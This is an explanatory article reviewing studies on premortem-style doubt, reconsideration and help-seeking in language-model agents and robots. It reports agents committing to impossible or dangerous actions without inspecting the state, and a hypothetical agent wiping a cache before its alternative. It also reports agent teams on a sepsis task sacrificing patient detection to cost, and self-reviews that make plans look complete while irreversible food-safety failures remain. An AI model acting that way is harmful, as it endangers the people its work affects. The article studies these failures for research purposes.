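A premortem is a planning exercise similar to the counter-hypothesis prompt, in which a team imagines that its plan has already failed and explains why. The psychologist Gary Klein described the method in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2007, citing a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington. *The premortem* quotes Klein as saying that imagining that an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". A blog post by iDoneThis makes a weaker claim about the same experiment, that people came up with reasons more efficiently, and often in more detail, when they treated an outcome as certain. Detailed reasons aren't necessarily correct, so I would not rely on the 30% figure.

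In *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) had 178 students assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. Imagining that the plan had failed (a premortem) lowered students' confidence about twice as much as listing its drawbacks did, whether or not they also listed its advantages. When the students then thought of solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group. The study tested only one plan, so it can't show whether a premortem lowers confidence more in bad plans than in good ones. A similar instruction did not significantly improve language models' forecasts, but someone who finds a weakness in a plan can also fix it.

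### An agent that prepares for being wrong

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Devil's Advocate*, built something like a premortem into every step of a web-browsing agent. The agent ran on GPT-4, so its scores are now of historical interest. It splits a task into subtasks and then works in a cycle:

1. It proposes an action.
2. It completes the sentence "If your answer above is not correct, instead, the next action should be:", once for each alternative it needs.
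3. It stores the alternatives in a stack and puts its original action on top.
4. It takes the top action and checks whether the result fits the subtask.
5. If the result fits, the agent carries on. If not, it returns to the earlier page and takes the next stored action.

If the stack runs out before the task is finished, the agent writes a new plan. In one task, it had to find the colour of a picture frame that a customer had bought in September 2022. It opened order 179 and stored order 175 as the alternative. Order 179 contained no picture frame, so the agent went back and opened order 175.

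On WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on realistic copies of websites, the agent succeeded 23.5% of the time after seven rounds. The researchers reported that this was 3.5 percentage points higher than earlier methods that also worked without example solutions. In their own runs with the same model, however, an agent based on tree search reached 22.7%, only about seven tasks fewer. A simpler planning agent reached 19.8%.

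No experiment removed only the follow-up question. The tree-search agent comes closest to such a control, because it could also go back and try alternatives, and it used the same prompts for proposing and checking actions. It generated alternatives by sampling several actions directly, and the researchers suspect that these were too similar. Asking what to do if the first answer is wrong may therefore work slightly better than asking the same question again, but the 0.8-point difference is weak evidence.

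The agent also revised its plan 45% less often than the tree-search agent (0.64 times per task against 1.16), though each attempt took slightly more actions. If the first plan counts as an attempt, these averages work out to about 11 actions per task, compared with 13 or 14 for the tree-search agent. These totals exclude the extra model calls needed to write alternatives.

The method doesn't prevent a harmful first action, because the original proposal is always on top of the stack. An agent that proposes wiping a cache would store "restart the service" as its alternative and still wipe the cache first. Backtracking works in WebArena because the agent can usually reload an earlier page, but that won't restore a deleted file.

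Wang, Cao and colleagues (*PreFlect*, 2026) give accidental deletion as a reason to criticise a plan before carrying it out. They warn that an unguided critic can invent problems, so they gave theirs a list of common planning errors. To make the list, they had an agent try each practice task three times, then compared its successes with its failures on the same task. The list has three entries: not checking an answer against every condition in the task, choosing an ineffective tool, and checking content too superficially.

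With this list, the agent scored 58.2% using GPT-4.1 and 59.4% using Gemini 2.5 Pro on GAIA, a benchmark of research and tool-use tasks. Both scores were well above the average of the other agents tested. The agent could also revise its plan midway, so the results can't be attributed to the advance criticism alone. GAIA mostly measures whether an agent finds the right answer, so the scores don't show whether the method would prevent a deletion.

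*Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) describes a design in which one model predicts what could go wrong and another decides what to do about it. The predictions are specific, for example that moving a substance will fail if it is not yet in a container. An agent can check this by looking for the container.

### Doubt that triggers a second look

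In these designs, the agent never has to reach a set level of confidence before it acts. Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, added that requirement. With each proposed action, their agent states its confidence from 0 to 1, its concerns, what information might be missing and which other actions it considered. If its confidence reaches a cut-off, such as 0.85, it acts. Otherwise, it rereads its own concerns, makes three new proposals, and takes the action with the highest score:

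score of an action = sum of the confidences of the proposals that chose it ÷ number of proposals

Suppose two of three proposals are to search the shelf, with confidences of 0.85 and 0.80, and the third is to examine the desk again, with a confidence of 0.90 (invented numbers). Searching the shelf scores (0.85 + 0.80)/3 = 0.55 and examining the desk scores 0.90/3 = 0.30, so the agent searches the shelf.

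One simulated household task was to examine a bowl with a desk lamp. An ordinary agent found the bowl, then kept picking it up and putting it down until it reached the 50-step limit. The new agent noticed after a few steps that it hadn't seen a lamp, searched elsewhere and finished within ten steps.

The table compares success rates on 140 household tasks and 140 online shopping tasks. The last column gives ECE on the household tasks, based on the agent's confidence at its final step.

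| Agent | Household | Shopping | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary agent | 63.6% | 29.3% | 0.306 |
| Records its doubts, with no further rule | 65.7% | 31.4% | 0.109 |
| Double-checks every step | 66.4% | 33.4% | 0.264 |
| Votes among six proposals at every step | 69.5% | 37.1% | 0.185 |
| Reconsiders when confidence is low | 72.9% | 38.6% | 0.205 |
| Records its doubts and reconsiders | 74.3% | 42.9% | 0.174 |

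The second row is the closest to a plain counter-hypothesis prompt. Writing down concerns and alternatives, and keeping them in memory, cut ECE by almost two thirds, but the agent completed only three more household tasks. Requiring it to reconsider when its confidence was low added 13. Better calibration therefore had little effect on task success until the agent had to act on its confidence. Extra attempts explain part of the gain from reconsidering, since voting among six proposals did nearly as well without asking for doubts.

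The full version completed 20 of the 51 household tasks that the ordinary agent failed, and failed 5 of the 89 that the ordinary agent completed. (The paper gives these as 14.3% of the failures and 3.6% of the successes, but the figures are consistent only as shares of all 140 tasks.) By the break-even rule for interruptions, reconsidering at these rates helps an agent that fails more than about one task in eight. That threshold is much lower than the 82% in the earlier pilot on household tasks, perhaps because this agent reconsidered a proposal before acting on it.

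In one task spoiled by reconsideration, the agent had correctly identified a pen on a desk. It then considered whether the pen was a pencil, went to look in a drawer and ran out of steps.

Reconsidering also made the agent more confident in over 90% of cases, and the increase was often larger in runs that later failed. Successful runs tended to start near the top of the confidence scale, so they had little room to rise. But in some failing runs, the agent became more confident in a wrong plan, when asking for doubts should have made it less confident. A rise in confidence after reflection is therefore a poor reason to skip a test.

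### Robots that ask for help

An agent that reconsiders alone can't find out what a person meant by an unclear instruction. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) gave robots a rule for deciding when to ask a person for help. In their main example, a robot is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. A language model lists four possible actions, the system adds "an option not listed here", and the model assigns a probability to each. The robot discards every option below a cut-off, then acts if one option remains or asks a person to choose if several do.

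The cut-off comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past cases to decide how many options to keep. The researchers collected 400 situations in which they knew the right action. For each one, they calculated

score = 1 − probability the model gave to the right action

and sorted the scores from lowest to highest. To keep the right action on the list at least 85% of the time, the basic method takes the 341st score, q, and keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q. (The researchers made the target slightly stricter to allow for an unlucky sample.)

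Suppose q is 0.70, so the cut-off is 0.30 (the numbers in this example are invented). If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.48 and the metal bowl 0.40, both stay on the list and the robot asks. If the person had said "the plastic bowl", the model might give 0.90 and 0.04, and the robot would act without asking.

This works even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated. A model that often gives the right action a low probability gets a lower cut-off, so it keeps more options and asks more questions. In a kitchen test, the planner reached its target with both PaLM 2 and the weaker GPT-3.5, but asked for help in 67% of cases with PaLM 2 and 86% with GPT-3.5.

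The PaLM 2 robot completed 76% of the kitchen tasks with help and 51% without it. It had the right plan 87% of the time, so some of the remaining failures came from carrying out the action. In simulation, the researchers tried simply telling the model to write the list of plausible actions itself, which performed worst of the methods they compared. The benefit depended on setting the cut-off from past cases as well as asking for alternatives.

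The guarantee holds only if new situations resemble the 400 examples, the person answers correctly, and the model has an accurate description of the objects. The rule also uses the same cut-off for every action, however harmful a mistake would be. A robot that is right 85% of the time could still put the metal bowl in the microwave in some of the other 15%. The action threshold would require stronger evidence for a dangerous action than for a harmless one.

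### What hesitation costs

When Ren and colleagues' robot sorted food over several steps, its success rate rose from 38% to 74%, but it asked a person for help in 92% of trials.

An agent that reconsiders alone uses more computation. In one set of runs by Zhang and colleagues, raising the cut-off from 0.85 to 0.95 increased calls to the model from 1,815 to 4,149, and the agent completed eight more of the 140 tasks. Reconsidering can also save steps by ending a fruitless search early, so the net effect on computation depends on how often the agent would otherwise get stuck.

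Agents can also overthink, which *The Danger of Overthinking* (Cuadron, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines as relying on internal reasoning while failing to seek or use feedback from the environment. The paper covers 4,018 attempts at software tasks by 19 models. Another model rated each attempt from 0 to 10 for overthinking, giving higher scores to agents that planned without acting, launched several dependent actions without waiting for results, or gave up because of what they predicted would happen.

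Models with higher overthinking scores tended to solve fewer tasks, but difficult tasks could have caused both the overthinking and the failures. OpenAI's o1 solved more tasks with high reasoning effort (29.1%, at a cost of $1,400) than with low effort (21.0%, for $400). Running the low-effort version twice and choosing the attempt with less overthinking raised its success rate to 27.3%, for $800. These are old models, but the result suggests judging an agent's reasoning partly by whether it leads to checks.

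A counter-hypothesis prompt could make overthinking worse if the agent answers each objection from imagination instead of checking the environment. Agents also fail to check before they act. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025), based on 900 agent runs, describes models guessing how data is organised instead of inspecting it.

Giving agents a way to check their assumptions may not be enough to prevent overconfident action. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) tested four models on planning problems that needed 2 to 30 actions. Agents that could inspect the current state often didn't, and committed to impossible or potentially dangerous actions. No prompting strategy or agent design reliably fixed this, and the most expensive ones raised costs by up to 20 to 30 times without improving average success. The paper recommends using a separate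 program to block actions whose requirements are not met. Such a program can block an impossible action even if the agent doesn't check it, but it won't block a possible action that is a bad idea unless someone has written a rule against it.

### Critics in a team of agents

Another option is to have other agents do the criticism. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of a manager and eight programmers running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions required the program to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

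The agents could not meet both goals and had to choose between saving money and catching more sepsis cases. The test had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so catching 27 cases would cost at least (27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500)/100 = $1,445 per patient.

Teams usually caught fewer cases than single agents. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview and about 35 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but about one point for the less capable Claude Sonnet 4.6.

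The researchers tried having paired reviewers, fellow programmers or the manager approve each piece of work, both with and without instructions to test the effect on the whole system's safety. None of these arrangements reliably closed the gap. Other changes worked better, at least on the sepsis task. The table shows how many percentage points each one added to the average safety score, compared with the plain team. The second task was to build a news recommender, whose safety score was the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

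| Change | Sepsis | News |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group chat | +12.5 (not significant) | +4.3 |
| Safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 (not significant) |
| Safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Safety lead and document | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| One agent instead of a team | +24.1 | +12.4 |

The safety lead was one programmer responsible for the whole system and allowed to change anyone's files. The safety document set out the whole system's requirements before the manager divided up the work. A named lead was very effective on the sepsis task but made little difference to the recommender, so using both the lead and the document is the safer recommendation.

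On the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, notice that it was missing patients and try to fix it. Differences in those three behaviours accounted statistically for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents on that task, but only 16% on the news task. The researchers observed these behaviours without controlling them, so even the sepsis result doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the gap.

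Still, the study suggests that what a critic can do matters as much as whether it criticises. A reviewer who checks one module may miss that the assembled program sends sick patients home. To catch and fix that error, someone must run the whole program and have the authority to change it. All the models came from Anthropic, so other companies' models may behave differently in teams.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

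The reviewers in those teams looked for problems, but they did not have to propose rival plans or explanations. *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) comes closest to testing whether asking for doubts prevents irreversible harm. Models wrote complete plans for 100 cooking tasks, and a program simulated each plan in a kitchen with 77 possible actions and 262 objects.

The simulator recorded failures that would not stop the plan from running. For example, an agent could cut raw chicken on a board and then use the unwashed board for salad vegetables. Each action works, but the salad is contaminated and no later step can fix it. Forgetting to salt a soup would not stop the plan either, but the agent can add salt later.

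In one condition, the model reviewed its draft once with a checklist and wrote a corrected plan. The checklist covered the state of objects, the requirements of each action, food safety, appliance safety and missing steps. The table shows the number of plans with failures before and after the review, for five of the six models. The last column is the number of plans with hidden failures minus the number with irreversible failures.

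| Model | Irreversible failure | Only recoverable hidden failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 24 → 14 | 32 → 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20 → 24 | 12 → 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28 → 16 | 1 → 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45 → 45 | 7 → 1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 36 → 40 | 12 → 2 |

Across the five models, the review cut the number of plans with only recoverable hidden failures from 64 to 8. Plans with an irreversible failure fell only from 153 to 139, and all of that net improvement came from GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The increases of four plans for Gemini and DeepSeek could be due to chance, but the average number of irreversible failures in Gemini's plans also rose, from 0.24 to 0.66. So a review can make a plan look more complete without fixing its most serious mistakes.

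A prompt that made the model reason explicitly about the state of the kitchen before each action did better, reducing the number of plans with irreversible failures by up to 75%. This is most likely because contamination is easier to notice when the model keeps track of what has touched the board. An agent about to wipe a cache could similarly state what the cache contains and whether a copy exists first.

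Neither prompt included a request for rival explanations, and the checklist pointed the models to food and appliance hazards, which a general request for doubts would not do. The models wrote their plans without seeing any results, so they couldn't run a test or ask a question before a risky step. None of these studies compares how often the same agent takes an irreversible action on a live system with and without a counter-hypothesis prompt. A direct test could use a disposable copy of a real system and include cases where deleting the data is correct, so that an agent that never deletes anything doesn't get a perfect score.
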